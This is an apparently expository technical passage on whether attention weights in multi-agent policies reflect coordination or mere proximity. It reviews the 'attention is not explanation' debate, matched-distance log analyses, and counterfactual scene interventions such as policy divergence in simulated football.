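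The post traces the bit by patching, which means copying internal vectors from one run into another and checking where this restores the original answer. The bit moved from its cell to the output across several layers. Similarly, an engineer who assumed that the teammate with the highest weight was an agent's partner could overlook the one teammate that the action depends on.

### The argument over attention in language processing

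Researchers in language processing have argued since 2019 about whether a heavily weighted input is responsible for a network's output. Most of their early experiments used networks that classify texts rather than choose actions, but the same question applies to both.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this in three ways. The first test ranked the words of each text by attention and compared that ranking with two others. One used gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change in a word's input, and the other used how much the output changed when the word was left out. For film reviews, the average rank correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leaving words out, where 1 is perfect agreement.

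Jain and Wallace then shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times. The prediction often barely changed, even when the original weights had been concentrated on a few words. Finally, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the prediction.

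One exception was diabetes detection from hospital discharge summaries, where changing the attention did change the prediction for patients the network had classed as diabetic. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in those summaries nearly determine the diagnosis. Changing the attention might likewise change a team policy's action when one partner has information that is available nowhere else.

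They attributed the weak correlations partly to their main networks' recurrent encoder, which could mix information about every other word into the vector for each word. With a simpler encoder that kept the words separate, the correlation with gradients for film reviews rose to about 0.65.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) ran an easier test of attention. They ignored any mixing before the attention layer and tested only whether the weights reflect the importance of the vectors that enter it. They removed the item with the highest weight, rescaled the remaining weights, and compared the effect with that of removing a random item. Removing the top item nearly always had the larger effect, and in most of the exceptions the two items had nearly equal weights.

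But the effects were often tiny. In 84% to 90% of documents across four datasets, neither removal changed the classification, even though these networks usually attended to ten or fewer sentences. Serrano and Smith also removed items one at a time until the classification changed, ordering them either by gradient or by attention weight. In every network with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the weight order did. In networks without an encoder, the weight order did about as well as the gradient order or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance, which seems a fair summary of mixed results.

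A change of classification is a coarse measure for a policy, which acts repeatedly. If removing a neighbour lowers the probability of turning left from 0.9 to 0.7, the most likely action stays the same, but the agent's path over a hundred steps may change. The KL divergence between the two action distributions would reflect this shift.

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) is the main reply to Jain and Wallace. It objects that they set the alternative weights by hand, separately for each text, in a network whose other parts had learned to work with the original weights. Their experiment showed that other weights could give the same output, but not that any trained network would compute them. A second explanation also does not make the first one false.

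Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest was to fix all weights at equal values and retrain. On one set of news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Where equal weights do as well as learned ones, they argued, shuffling the weights proves nothing, because the task never needed attention. Equal weights also barely reduced the reward in Iqbal and Sha's Cooperative Navigation, so a plot of the learned weights would explain little there.

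The second test was to train eight networks from different seeds to see how much attention varies by chance. It varied widely for texts without signs of diabetes, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace had found seemed less remarkable.

In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the learned weights to a simpler network that considers each word on its own. On film reviews, that network reached an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.888 when it learned its own weights and 0.863 with equal weights. The learned weights therefore held some information about which words matter, even for a different network.

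For the last test, they trained complete networks to copy the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible. This worked on all four datasets they tried, so very different attention can accompany nearly the same predictions. But the new weights were poor guides for the simpler network on three of the four datasets. On film reviews, its F1 score with these weights was 0.700.

Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what we want from one. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people and faithful if it reflects what the model computes. The story about two StarCraft soldiers protecting a weakened ally is plausible, but we can't tell from the attention map it came from whether it is faithful.

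None of these studies had looked closely at the value vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, did so in the language model BERT. They measured the length of

$$\alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)W^O,$$

where $f(x)$ is the value vector after the head's output matrix $W^O$ and $b^V$ is a learned constant. Earlier work had found that BERT gives high weights to the marker that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these markers contribute little, because their vectors tend to be short where their weights are high. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69. This supports the view that a head puts its weight on the marker when it has nothing to collect.

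For ordinary words, the correlation between weight and vector length was only −0.06, so short vectors do not generally cancel high weights. But in one head the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest. In a separate translation model, the lengths of the contributions matched German words to their English translations more accurately than the weights did.

The same calculation would take little compute for most team policies. It would show whether a heavily weighted neighbour adds anything to the blend, but not whether the addition differs from what the other neighbours supply or whether later layers use it.

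### From viewing heads to intervening on them

It is still contested whether attention weights are evidence of how a model works, according to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026). People continue to use them for debugging anyway, as *In Transformer We Trust?* notes.

Much recent work has moved from viewing attention to intervening on it. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review this shift in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* and argue that attention plots are good for suggesting hypotheses, but that testing those hypotheses requires changing the model. The basic method is to set one head's output to zero and measure the loss in performance.

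Testing a head's importance by setting its output to zero has two problems. If two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, so both look unimportant until we remove them together. A zero output may also be unlike anything the later layers received in training, in which case some of the damage comes from the unfamiliar input. Substituting the head's average output reduces this second problem.

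A single head may not be the right thing to examine. *Progress on Attention*, a preliminary 2025 report by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team, describes breaking an attention layer of an 18-layer language model into many small features, each of which could draw on several heads. When each feature was limited to one head, two to four times as many usually had to be active for the same accuracy. The report presents why models attend where they do as the main unsolved problem. For a team policy, the problem is whether proximity or coordination explains the attention. A policy with one attention layer and a few heads has less room to spread a function out, so it may be easier to study than a language model.

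### Testing attention as an explanation of team behaviour

Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025) provide the most direct evidence about teams in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*. They trained simulated robots in teams of three, four and five on three tasks. In the first, each robot drives to its own goal without sensing the others and has to avoid collisions using information the others send. In the second, the team passes through a narrow gap and regroups in formation on the other side. In the third, the robots search for a landmark, which counts as found once at least two robots reach it together. Every policy had a single attention layer, and each robot could attend to every robot in the team, including itself.

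In this study, an explanation is a set of links between robots, with a strength for each link. Kailas and colleagues compared three ways of producing one. GraphMask keeps or drops each link entirely. GNNExplainer searches for strengths that preserve as much information about the policy's output as possible. Attention Explainer uses the attention weights as strengths.

To score an explanation, they ran the policy with all links ($G$), with only the links in the explanation ($G_S$), and with only what the explanation leaves out ($G \setminus G_S$). If $F$ is the policy's output, the first score is

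$$|F(G) - F(G \setminus G_S)| - |F(G) - F(G_S)|.$$

It is high if removing the explained links changes the output a lot and keeping only those links changes it little. The second score, called unfaithfulness, is

$$1 - \exp\big(-\mathrm{KL}(F(G)\,\|\,F(G_S))\big).$$

It is 0 if the explained links alone reproduce the action distribution, and it approaches 1 as the two distributions move apart.

GNNExplainer did best on the first score. On unfaithfulness, the plain attention weights were slightly better than GNNExplainer in five of the nine combinations of task and team size, and slightly worse in the other four. This is a respectable result for attention, and it fits the language experiments. In the navigation and search tasks, each robot's token contains only its own observations, so a weight on the token is a weight on that robot.

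Kailas and colleagues then retrained the policies with a penalty on attention entropy,

$$H(\alpha) = -\sum_j \alpha_j \log \alpha_j,$$

which is highest when the weights are equal and zero when one robot receives all the attention. Attention Explainer became the best of the three methods on both scores. Kailas and colleagues report little or no loss in task performance, although the results vary. For teams of four in the narrow gap, the average reward fell from 44.5 to 32.1, while the success rate rose from 0.69 to 1.

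Some of the improvement may come from the scoring method. Suppose the test multiplies the information on each link by the link's strength. Attention Explainer uses the attention weights as strengths, so each weight applies twice, and a robot with weight $\alpha_j$ contributes $\alpha_j^2 v_j$ instead of $\alpha_j v_j$. With two weights of 0.5, each contribution is halved. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the larger contribution keeps 99% of its size, so the output hardly changes. Concentrated attention would then score well no matter which robot received it. Concentration also has a real benefit, because a policy that takes nearly all its information from one robot is easier to describe with a list of weights.

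The mathematical argument for the penalty is weaker than it looks. Kailas and colleagues measure the difference between an explanation and what it leaves out by summing $|2\alpha_{ij} - 1|$ over all pairs of robots. They show that this sum is lowest when attention is equal and conclude that reducing entropy increases it. But the sum stays at its lowest value as long as no weight exceeds one half. For example, changing three equal weights to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 lowers the entropy but leaves the sum unchanged.

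Concentrated attention can also be driven entirely by proximity. In the earlier example, where a Gaussian kernel sets the weights from distance alone, reducing $\sigma$ from 2 to 0.5 would give the nearest neighbour more than 99% of the attention and lower the entropy from about 0.91 to 0.02. A policy could satisfy the penalty in this way, or by having each robot attend only to itself.

The faithfulness scores would not distinguish coordination from proximity. They measure whether the action depends on the links in the explanation, and when a robot swerves around its closest neighbour, its action depends on that neighbour too. Kailas and colleagues did not test whether the robot that received the most attention was simply the closest.

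### Agents that learn to share their attention

The attention discussed so far is internal to one agent, and the other agents never observe it. Some researchers have instead made attention part of the training objective or a signal between agents.

Lee and colleagues rewarded agents for attending to the same places. Their agents see a grid as an image, and each produces a map of how much attention it gives every cell. At each step, the shared bonus is

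$$r^{\mathrm{JA}} = -\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \mathrm{JSD}(A^i \,\|\, A^j),$$

where $A^i$ is agent $i$'s map and JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a symmetric measure based on KL divergence that is zero when two maps match. The weight on this bonus starts at zero and rises during training, since early attention is mostly noise.

The bonus helped in a hunting task. A berry is worth one point to the agent that collects it. A stag is worth five points to both agents, but one must stand beside it while the other catches it. Agents without the bonus collected only berries, whereas those with it learned to attend to the stag at the same time and catch it. Some of the agents without the bonus had the same attention architecture, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the difference.

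In another task, agents were supposed to collect the same kind of coin as the others, but there was no penalty for taking the wrong one, so they could do well by ignoring each other. The bonus for matching attention made no difference to performance, and agents attended to the area around themselves with or without it.

These agents never see one another's attention maps. Matching maps show that the bonus worked, and the hunting scores show that it changed what the agents learned. But what an agent attends to can still differ from what determines its action, especially since memory and position can also influence the action.

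Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, go further and give each agent its partner's attention map from the previous step as part of its input. They also point out that if matched attention alone is rewarded, agents that train together may learn to attend to an arbitrary place as a private convention, which is useless with a partner from another training run.

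The simplest test is a game in which two players try to pick the same one of five cards. They have seven steps to settle on a card before each makes a private choice. Other-play, an existing training method, shuffles the colours and positions separately for each player, so they cannot agree on a fixed rule such as always picking green. The new method, MATE, adds the partner's map and a training term that steers each agent's attention towards the objects its partner will attend to next.

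MATE agents picked the same card as partners from separate training runs 82% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Agents with the matching bonus of Lee and colleagues did perfectly with the partners they had trained with, but no better than chance with new ones. When Benintendi and colleagues left the partner's map out of MATE's input, the agents did no better than with other-play alone, which was also at chance.

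In this game, agents coordinate through attention. An agent's attention map is the only way for its partner to learn during the game which card it favours, so changing the map can change the partner's choice. Proximity cannot explain the result, because the agents have no location and each sees the cards in a different order. But the experiment shows only that an agent's attention affects its partner's action, not that it affects the agent's own. An agent could in principle send a useful signal with its attention while using other information to choose its own action.

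The advantage is smaller when agents can see less of each other's attention. In a cooking game where only one agent knows the recipe, MATE scored 132 with new partners and other-play scored 117. The agents' fields of view overlapped for only about 262 of 400 steps, and each agent received only the part of its partner's attention map that fell within its own view.

Distance may also matter in the third task, where two agents on a grid must reach an apple together to collect it. Other-play agents each attended to their own surroundings, while MATE agents converged on the same apple and scored 0.446 with new partners, about twice the 0.229 of standard training. The attention maps don't show how the pairs settled on an apple. They may have chosen the one with the shortest combined walk, in which case their attention would be coordinated but still depend on distance. One test would be to move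 only the partner, which would often change the attention of an agent looking for a shared target but not of one attending to the apple closest to itself.

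## Comparing recorded attention at equal distance

Moving one partner while keeping everything else fixed requires control over the game, and often an engineer has only a log of earlier runs. Each row of the log records the attention weight one agent gave to one entity it could see at one moment, the distance between them, and whether the entity was the agent's partner in a joint task at the time. The engineer can use the log to check whether partners received more attention than other agents at the same distance, but not to find out what the policy would have done in a different scene.

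### A gap that disappears within each bin

Suppose a policy weights other agents only by distance, giving 0.5 to those near and 0.1 to those far. Partners are near 80% of the time and non-partners 20% of the time. The average weight is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.42$ for partners and $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.18$ for non-partners. Partners get more than twice as much attention, although the policy treats partners and non-partners at the same distance identically.

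A matched-distance comparison sorts the rows into distance bins and compares partners with non-partners inside each bin.

| | Near | Far | All rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.42 |
| Non-partners | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Gap | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

If the policy instead added 0.05 to its attention for a partner at any distance, the gap in the averages would be 0.29 and the gap within each bin would be 0.05. Someone who saw only the averages might attribute the whole 0.29 to coordination, although more than four fifths of it comes from where partners tend to be.

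The bins have to be narrow. If the near bin runs from 0 to 5 metres, and the partners in it are mostly at 1 metre while the non-partners are mostly at 4, a policy that uses only distance will still produce a gap in attention between the two groups. Each bin also needs enough rows for both partners and non-partners, which a log of the table-carrying task could not provide.

A large number of rows can be misleading too. Two robots that stand together for a minute produce 600 rows at ten rows per second, but only one encounter. Calculating the gap within each run and then averaging over runs is safer than pooling, which can distort the result, as it did for the correlation between risk and attention that Benabdelouahad and colleagues measured in driving.

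### Partial correlation and distance-only baselines

Partial correlation removes the effect of distance with a formula instead of bins. If $r_{AP}$ is the correlation between attention and partnership, and $r_{AD}$ and $r_{PD}$ are their correlations with distance, the partial correlation is

$$r_{AP \cdot D} = \frac{r_{AP} - r_{AD}\, r_{PD}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AD}^2)(1 - r_{PD}^2)}}.$$

In the invented policy, with equal numbers of partners and non-partners and distance coded as 0 for near and 1 for far, the correlation between partnership and distance is −0.6. If random noise in the weights brings the correlation between attention and distance to −0.9, the correlation between attention and partnership is 0.54. The numerator is then $0.54 - 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0$, which is the right answer.

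Partial correlation removes only a straight-line relation with distance, but attention often falls along a curve. Suppose a log has two partners, at 1 and 4 metres, with weights of 0.5 and 0.1, and two non-partners, both at 2.5 metres, with weights of 0.2. One smooth curve of distance fits all four rows. Yet the partial correlation between attention and partnership is exactly 1, the maximum, because the best straight line passes below both partners and above both non-partners. Sorting the rows into distance bins would show that no distance has both partners and non-partners, so this log can't be used to compare them at equal distance.

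A distance-only baseline predicts every weight from distances alone and then checks how much of the real attention it misses. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Navigation in Crowds by Graph Convolutional Networks with Attention*, used this one, a version of the Gaussian kernel:

$$\hat{\alpha}_{ij} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/\sigma^2)}{\sum_r \exp(-d_{ir}^2/\sigma^2)},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance from agent $i$ to neighbour $j$. Unlike bins, this baseline takes account of who else is in view, which affects every softmax weight.

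To apply this baseline to a log, we would fit $\sigma$ to the policy's attention weights in some runs and test the predictions on others. If adding partnership to the model hardly improves the predictions, we have little evidence that partners get special attention. But an improvement may not reflect coordination. If the true curve is not Gaussian, partnership can make up for the poor fit, as it did with the straight line.

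### Three mice in a cage

Li, Ke and colleagues (2026) made a large-scale matched-distance comparison in *Learning When Visual Context Matters for Mouse Behavior Analysis*. Their model labels mouse behaviour in video recordings, such as chasing or huddling. It doesn't choose actions, so its weights are not evidence about any policy's decisions. But the same question about closeness arises, since two mice may be near each other because one is chasing the other or because they are just passing.

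The comparison uses recordings of three mice. At each moment, an attention layer combines information about all three, so each mouse can attend to itself and the other two. Li and colleagues worried that this attention might "collapse into a distance kernel". They recorded the attention weights before the network had trained on any behaviour labels, and averaged them over heads. For each pair of mice, they also recorded the distance, whether it was shrinking, and whether the attending mouse was performing any of the labelled behaviours. They then sorted these records into 12 bins by distance.

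The correlation between attention and distance was 0.003. With distance controlled for, the correlation between attention and the change in distance was −0.003. The average weights were also nearly flat across the bins, so a curved relationship, which a correlation can miss, is unlikely.

Rows in which the attending mouse was interacting had higher attention in every bin, by 0.019 on average. Among the closest quarter of rows, Cohen's $d$, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation, was 0.21, a small effect by convention. If the weights in both groups followed bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen interacting row would have a higher weight than a randomly chosen non-interacting row about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

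This is good evidence that the attention does not depend on distance alone. Li and colleagues also conclude that interaction status drives it, but that is a strong claim for a gap of 0.019, given that an even share among three mice is 0.33.

Another problem is that the label describes the attending mouse, not the pair. If mouse A chases mouse B while mouse C sits in a corner, A's rows for B and C both count as interacting. A's three weights sum to one, so its weights on B and C can both rise only if its weight on itself falls. Higher attention at every distance may therefore mean that the model relies less on a mouse's own movements while that mouse is interacting, without singling out the mouse it is interacting with. Labelling each pair separately and comparing A's weights on B and C at the same moment would show whether the model singles out B.

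The line may also be flat across distances because the network does not need attention to bring in the distance and direction to the other two mice, which each mouse's input already includes. A robot policy whose tokens lack this information could behave quite differently.

### Crowds and human gaze

Researchers working on robots in crowds raised the problem of distance early. In *Social Attention*, Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017) set out to estimate how much each pedestrian matters to another "irrespective of their proximity". In their example, two people walking at opposite ends of a long hallway don't need to react to each other yet, but if one starts running, the other adjusts while still far away. A model that considers only a small neighbourhood would miss this.

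Their network predicts where pedestrians will walk and chooses no actions. It observes 3.2 seconds of movement, predicts the next 4.8 seconds, and can attend to everyone in the scene. Its average error was 0.30 metres, compared with 0.37 for Social LSTM, an earlier predictor limited to a local neighbourhood. This suggests distant people are useful for prediction, but the networks also differ in other ways.

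The direct evidence about the weights comes from six plotted scenes, which Vemula and colleagues divide into three successes and three failures. In one success, a moving pedestrian farther away gets more attention than people standing nearby. In two of the failures, the network gives high weights to people too far away to have any influence and ignores nearby people who matter more. The weights therefore depended on more than closeness, but the plots don't show that the weights followed importance, which the researchers judged for each scene. They did not compare pedestrians at matched distances.

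Such a comparison would also have to account for crowd size, because this network multiplies its scores by the number of other pedestrians before the softmax. If two people's scores differ by 0.1 before this scaling, one gets about 1.2 times the other's weight when only those two are present, but 2.7 times when there are ten people. Attention would therefore look more selective in a crowd even if each person's score before scaling stayed the same.

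Chen and colleagues used human gaze as an outside standard for importance. Volunteers steered a simulated robot through real pedestrian recordings with a joystick while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The researchers trained a network on about 1,700 examples to predict how much gaze each pedestrian attracts. They then compared the measured gaze with the weights from this network, from the distance formula above, and from SARL, a navigation method that learns its own attention weights through reinforcement learning.

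| Weights | Correlation with gaze | KL divergence from gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on gaze | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Distance only | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Learned by SARL | 0.63 | 0.92 |

SARL's attention matched gaze only slightly better than distance did, and it is tempting to conclude that SARL had learned little more than distance. But the table compares each set with gaze and never compares the two sets with each other. If two sets of numbers have correlations $r_1$ and $r_2$ with a third, the correlation between them can be anywhere in the range

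$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1 - r_1^2)(1 - r_2^2)}.$$

If the two sets of weights correlate with gaze at 0.61 and 0.63 on the same data, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from −0.23 to almost exactly 1. They could therefore have been nearly identical or largely unrelated. For example, people steering through a crowd may look both at those close by and at those about to cross their path. The distance weights could match gaze on the close ones, while SARL's weights match it on the ones about to cross.

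The small advantage of 0.63 over 0.61 doesn't show that SARL had learned something beyond distance either. Chen and colleagues set $\sigma^2$ to 2 because it gave the best navigation results, not because it resembled gaze, so another value might have matched gaze better than SARL did.

Navigation policies trained with each kind of weight were also tested in five crowds. The average success rate was 73.5% with gaze-trained weights, 70.0% with equal weights for everyone, 67.0% with SARL's weights and 66.5% with distance weights, so on average favouring close pedestrians was worse than having no preference. In the densest crowd, with about 30 people in view, equal weights did worst, at 38.7%, and distance weights reached 40.5%. Whether distance is useful to a policy therefore seems to depend on how crowded the scene is.

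### The same view in different parts of a map

Bins match distances only approximately, but hand-built scenes can match them exactly. Motokawa and Sugawara built such scenes in their 2023 paper, using a new version of the object game. Eight agents collect two types of object, and each agent earns points only for certain types in certain quarters of the map. The policies use the DA6-X network, in which information from outside an agent's 7-by-7 view, such as its position on the map, can change how the agent attends to what is inside the view. In the older DA3-X network, this information does not affect attention to the local view.

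Agent B collects triangles in the upper right and lower left of the map, while agent C collects them only in the top half. Motokawa and Sugawara showed B the same view in both of its areas, with one triangle close on its right, C beside that triangle, and another triangle farther away on the left. In the upper right, where C can compete for the closer triangle, B gave C an attention weight of 0.128 and went left. In the lower left, where C does not collect triangles, B gave C a weight of 0.106 and took the closer triangle. The distances were the same in both areas, so distance cannot explain the difference in attention.

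C's role may not explain the difference either. Motokawa and Sugawara also tested B in both places without C. B's weight on the closer triangle rose from 0.177 in the upper right to 0.229 in the lower left, and its weight on the farther one rose from 0.089 to 0.197. Both changes are larger than the 0.022 difference in the weight on C, and neither involves another agent. Since the weights share a fixed total, C could have received less in the lower left simply because the triangles received more.

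B's moves are better evidence than its attention weights. In the upper right, B took the closer triangle when alone and the farther one when C was there. In the lower left, it took the closer triangle with or without C. With every distance held fixed, C's presence changed B's action only where C could compete. But as in the first version of the game, a selfish agent would have reason to do the same.

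In another pair of scenes, B also received the positions of all objects on the map. One triangle was on each side of B, at equal distances, and C was near the right-hand one. B gave C a weight of 0.062 and went left. When Motokawa and Sugawara placed seven more objects to the right, outside B's view, the weight on C doubled to 0.124 and B went right. They suggest that C had become a competitor for those objects. But when they added the same objects to a scene without C, B's weight on the right-hand triangle also rose, from 0.130 to 0.179. B may just attend more to whatever is on the side it is heading towards.

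The two interpretations are also hard to combine. In the first pair of scenes, B yields to C when it attends more to C, and in the second, B follows C towards the same objects. Either is possible, but an observer who saw only the higher weight could not have predicted whether B would yield or follow.

The evidence is a few hand-picked scenes, and Motokawa and Sugawara acknowledge that they did not evaluate the explanations quantitatively. They also did not blank C's part of the input or fix its weight while keeping the rest of the scene unchanged. A summary vector carries information about the map to the layers that choose the action, so B's move could change with B's location even if its attention to C stayed the same.

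### A distant teammate in StarCraft

A more recent claim about proximity is based on a single StarCraft battle. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that summarises each agent's history as a set of learned vectors, called concepts. The network combines all agents' concepts into a shared context vector, which it uses to weight each concept when estimating the value of an action. The researchers use the same quantities to calculate a "dependency strength" that is supposed to measure how much one agent relies on another.

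At the start of the battle, Agent 1 depended almost equally on its two teammates, at 0.502 and 0.498. Near the end, Agent 3 chased an enemy while Agent 1 supported it from a distance, and Agent 1's dependency on Agent 3 rose to 0.541. Sun and colleagues conclude that the network prioritises interaction "over mere spatial proximity". The change is evidence against a simple distance rule, which would have favoured the closer teammate.

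The rise in Agent 1's dependency on Agent 3 was about 0.04 in one battle, and the paper does not report how much the score normally varies. It also does not compare teammates at equal distances. The paper found that dependency on a teammate tends to fall as that teammate loses health. If the closer teammate had been hurt, Agent 1's dependency on Agent 3 would have risen even without the chase.

The formula for the score has a more basic problem. For a concept $x$ of agent $i$ and a concept $y$ of agent $j$, it multiplies a query $q$, computed from the shared context, by a linear function of $x$ and $y$ joined end to end. A linear function of two joined vectors is a sum of one part for each, so the score for the pair is

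$$q \cdot (W_1 x + W_2 y + b) = q \cdot W_1 x + q \cdot W_2 y + q \cdot b .$$

Adding up the scores over all pairs of concepts gives a total of the form $u_i + s_j$, where $u_i$ depends on agent $i$ and $s_j$ on agent $j$, apart from the context they share. A softmax over teammates then turns the totals into dependency strengths:

$$D_{ij} = \frac{\exp(u_i + s_j)}{\sum_{r \neq i} \exp(u_i + s_r)} = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{\sum_{r \neq i} \exp(s_r)} .$$

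The term for agent $i$ cancels, so the printed formula ranks the teammates in the same order for every agent and contains nothing specific to the relation between Agent 1 and Agent 3. The code may include a nonlinear step that the formula omits. Without one, a rise to 0.541 can mean that Agent 3 became more prominent in the battle as a whole, but not that Agent 1 in particular came to depend on it.

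### What equal distance leaves open

Even an exact match depends on which distance we measure. *RigidFormer* (2026) presents a network that predicts how solid objects move and collide but does not choose actions. On one dataset, objects in contact received 1.96 times as much attention as objects that were never close, and 1.59 times as much when the distance between their centres was the same. On two other datasets, matching reduced the ratio only from 1.78 to 1.75 and from 1.28 to 1.22. Most of the difference therefore remained after matching. However, the paper defines contact as surfaces being less than a centimetre apart. Two long objects can touch while their centres are far apart, so matching the distance between centres does not ensure that their surfaces are equally close. For robots with long arms or bulky loads, the gap between their bodies may be the better measure.

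Speed and heading can also differ between agents that are equally far away. *Direction-Aware Kinematics-Conditioned Graph Hypernetwork for Human Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes another model that predicts motion without choosing actions. The interaction strengths it learned for pedestrians fall only mildly with distance. They are higher when two people are about to reach their closest point, and highest when they are walking towards each other. A policy that had learned only to avoid collisions could therefore show a matched-distance gap if partners tend to approach each other, as two robots do when one hands the other a part.

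We could also match on speed and heading, but that would leave few rows to compare. Twelve distance bins, four speeds and four headings make 192 combinations, so 2,000 rows of partners would average about ten per combination. If partners always approach each other and non-partners never do, no amount of logged data can separate the effect of partnership on attention from the effect of approaching.

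A gap in attention also does not show any effect on the agent's action. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested this for a network that plans a car's speed and path, by removing each object in turn from more than 80,000 simulated scenes. On straight single-lane roads, when the strictest version of their attention measure singled out one object, removing that object changed the plan appreciably in only 27.9% of cases. They counted a change only if the planned speed shifted by more than 2 metres per second or the path by more than 1.5 metres on average, so removal may have had smaller effects in the other cases. The network tended to attend more to the vehicle directly ahead, whether or not that vehicle affected the plan. A partner could likewise receive extra attention at every distance and still make little difference to what the agent does.

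## Changing the scene to see what the policy responds to

With a simulator, we can test whether a partner affects an agent's action by changing something about the partner and running the policy again. This is called a scene intervention. In an edited scene, unlike in a log, we can make a partner and a bystander differ in just one respect.

### Moving an agent or changing its role

Researchers can test the effect of distance by moving an agent while keeping its role fixed, and the effect of partnership by swapping its role, goal or identity while keeping its position fixed.

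A teammate's position and role are hard to change separately. In the table-carrying task, a humanoid's grip depends partly on where it stands, so moving it can also change its job. In the object game, a teammate that moves may become the closest agent to a different object. After moving a teammate, we have to check that its role is still the same. The new scene also has to be one that could occur, because a policy may react oddly to an impossible one, such as a teammate inside a wall.

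We can make the change only in the policy's observation and compare its action probabilities before and after, which measures the policy's immediate response. We can also make the change in the simulated world and let the game continue. This shows what the response leads to, but the other agents then react as well, so later differences have several causes.

An immediate comparison can miss the effect of a swap that the policy cannot observe. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to make soup in Overcooked, a cooperative kitchen game. Its partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served soup. The agent never observed these speeds, but it could choose which of the two jobs its partner did. Halfway through a 600-step episode, the researchers replaced a partner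 that was fast at preparing with one that was fast at serving.

The agent had mostly assigned the old partner to preparing, and it mostly assigned the new one to serving. Soup production recovered in all three kitchens tested. One step after the swap, the agent's action probabilities would probably have looked normal, since the new partner had not yet done anything to reveal its speed. To detect a response to a hidden trait like this, we have to follow the agent's behaviour for many steps. The agent had a memory but no attention layer, so a policy can adapt to a partner without attention weights.

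### Measuring the change in the policy

Counterfactual policy divergence measures how much an intervention changes the policy. It is the average KL divergence between the policy's action distributions before and after we replace part of the observation with valid alternatives. If $o$ is the original observation and $o'_b$ is the same observation with new information about object $b$, then

$$\mathrm{CPD}(b) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\,\mathbb{E}_{o'_b}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o'_b)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o)\big)\Big],$$

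where $\pi$ is the policy and the two averages run over scenes and over alternatives.

Suppose an agent turns left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. We move its teammate to three other places, and the probability of turning left becomes 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. The KL divergences are 0, 0.09 and 0.53, so the teammate's average influence in this scene is about 0.21.

We have to calculate the divergence within each scene before averaging across scenes. If moving a partner makes an agent turn left in half of all scenes and right in the other half, the overall share of left turns stays the same, even though the partner affects every decision. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes this flaw in an existing measure of how messages affect actions. That measure is calculated from all games pooled together, so it can be zero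 even when a listener responds correctly to every message.

Randomness in the policy also affects the result. If a policy draws a continuous action from a bell curve of width $\sigma$, and moving the teammate shifts the centre of that curve by $\delta$, the KL divergence is

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Halving $\sigma$ makes the divergence four times as large for the same shift. Policies often become less random during training, so a rising divergence may not mean that the teammate matters more. The ratio between two objects' divergences is more reliable, because $\sigma$ cancels. But this ratio compares squared shifts, so a divergence 40 times as large corresponds to a shift only about 6 times as large.

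### A teammate's influence in simulated football

*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) introduced counterfactual policy divergence in a study of two-a-side football. At each step, the researchers replaced one part of a player's observation, such as the teammate's position, with each of ten valid alternatives and used KL divergence to measure how much the policy's output changed. They used this method only on a policy without memory, because edited observations would not match what a policy with memory had already stored.

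The ball's position had the largest influence, which peaked early in training, when players mostly chased the ball. The influence of other players' positions levelled off, then grew after about 5 billion training steps as teammates spread out and ran less directly at the ball. The teammate's position had more influence than either opponent's, especially between 5 and 20 billion steps.

This growth is hard to explain by proximity. Suppose a policy responds only to whether its teammate is within 5 metres, a random new position is that close 20% of the time, and any change between close and far gives a divergence of 1. A teammate that starts close will be far after 80% of replacements, so its average influence is 0.8. One that starts far has an average influence of 0.2. If teammates are close 70% of the time, the overall average is $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$. If they spread out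 and are close only 30% of the time, the average falls to 0.38, whereas influence rose in the football study.

Proximity could still explain the rise if players had learned to react much more strongly to a close teammate, or if their actions had become less random. Reporting the divergence separately for close and distant teammates would have tested the first possibility. Collision avoidance probably does not explain the rise, because Liu and colleagues had switched off physical contact between players.

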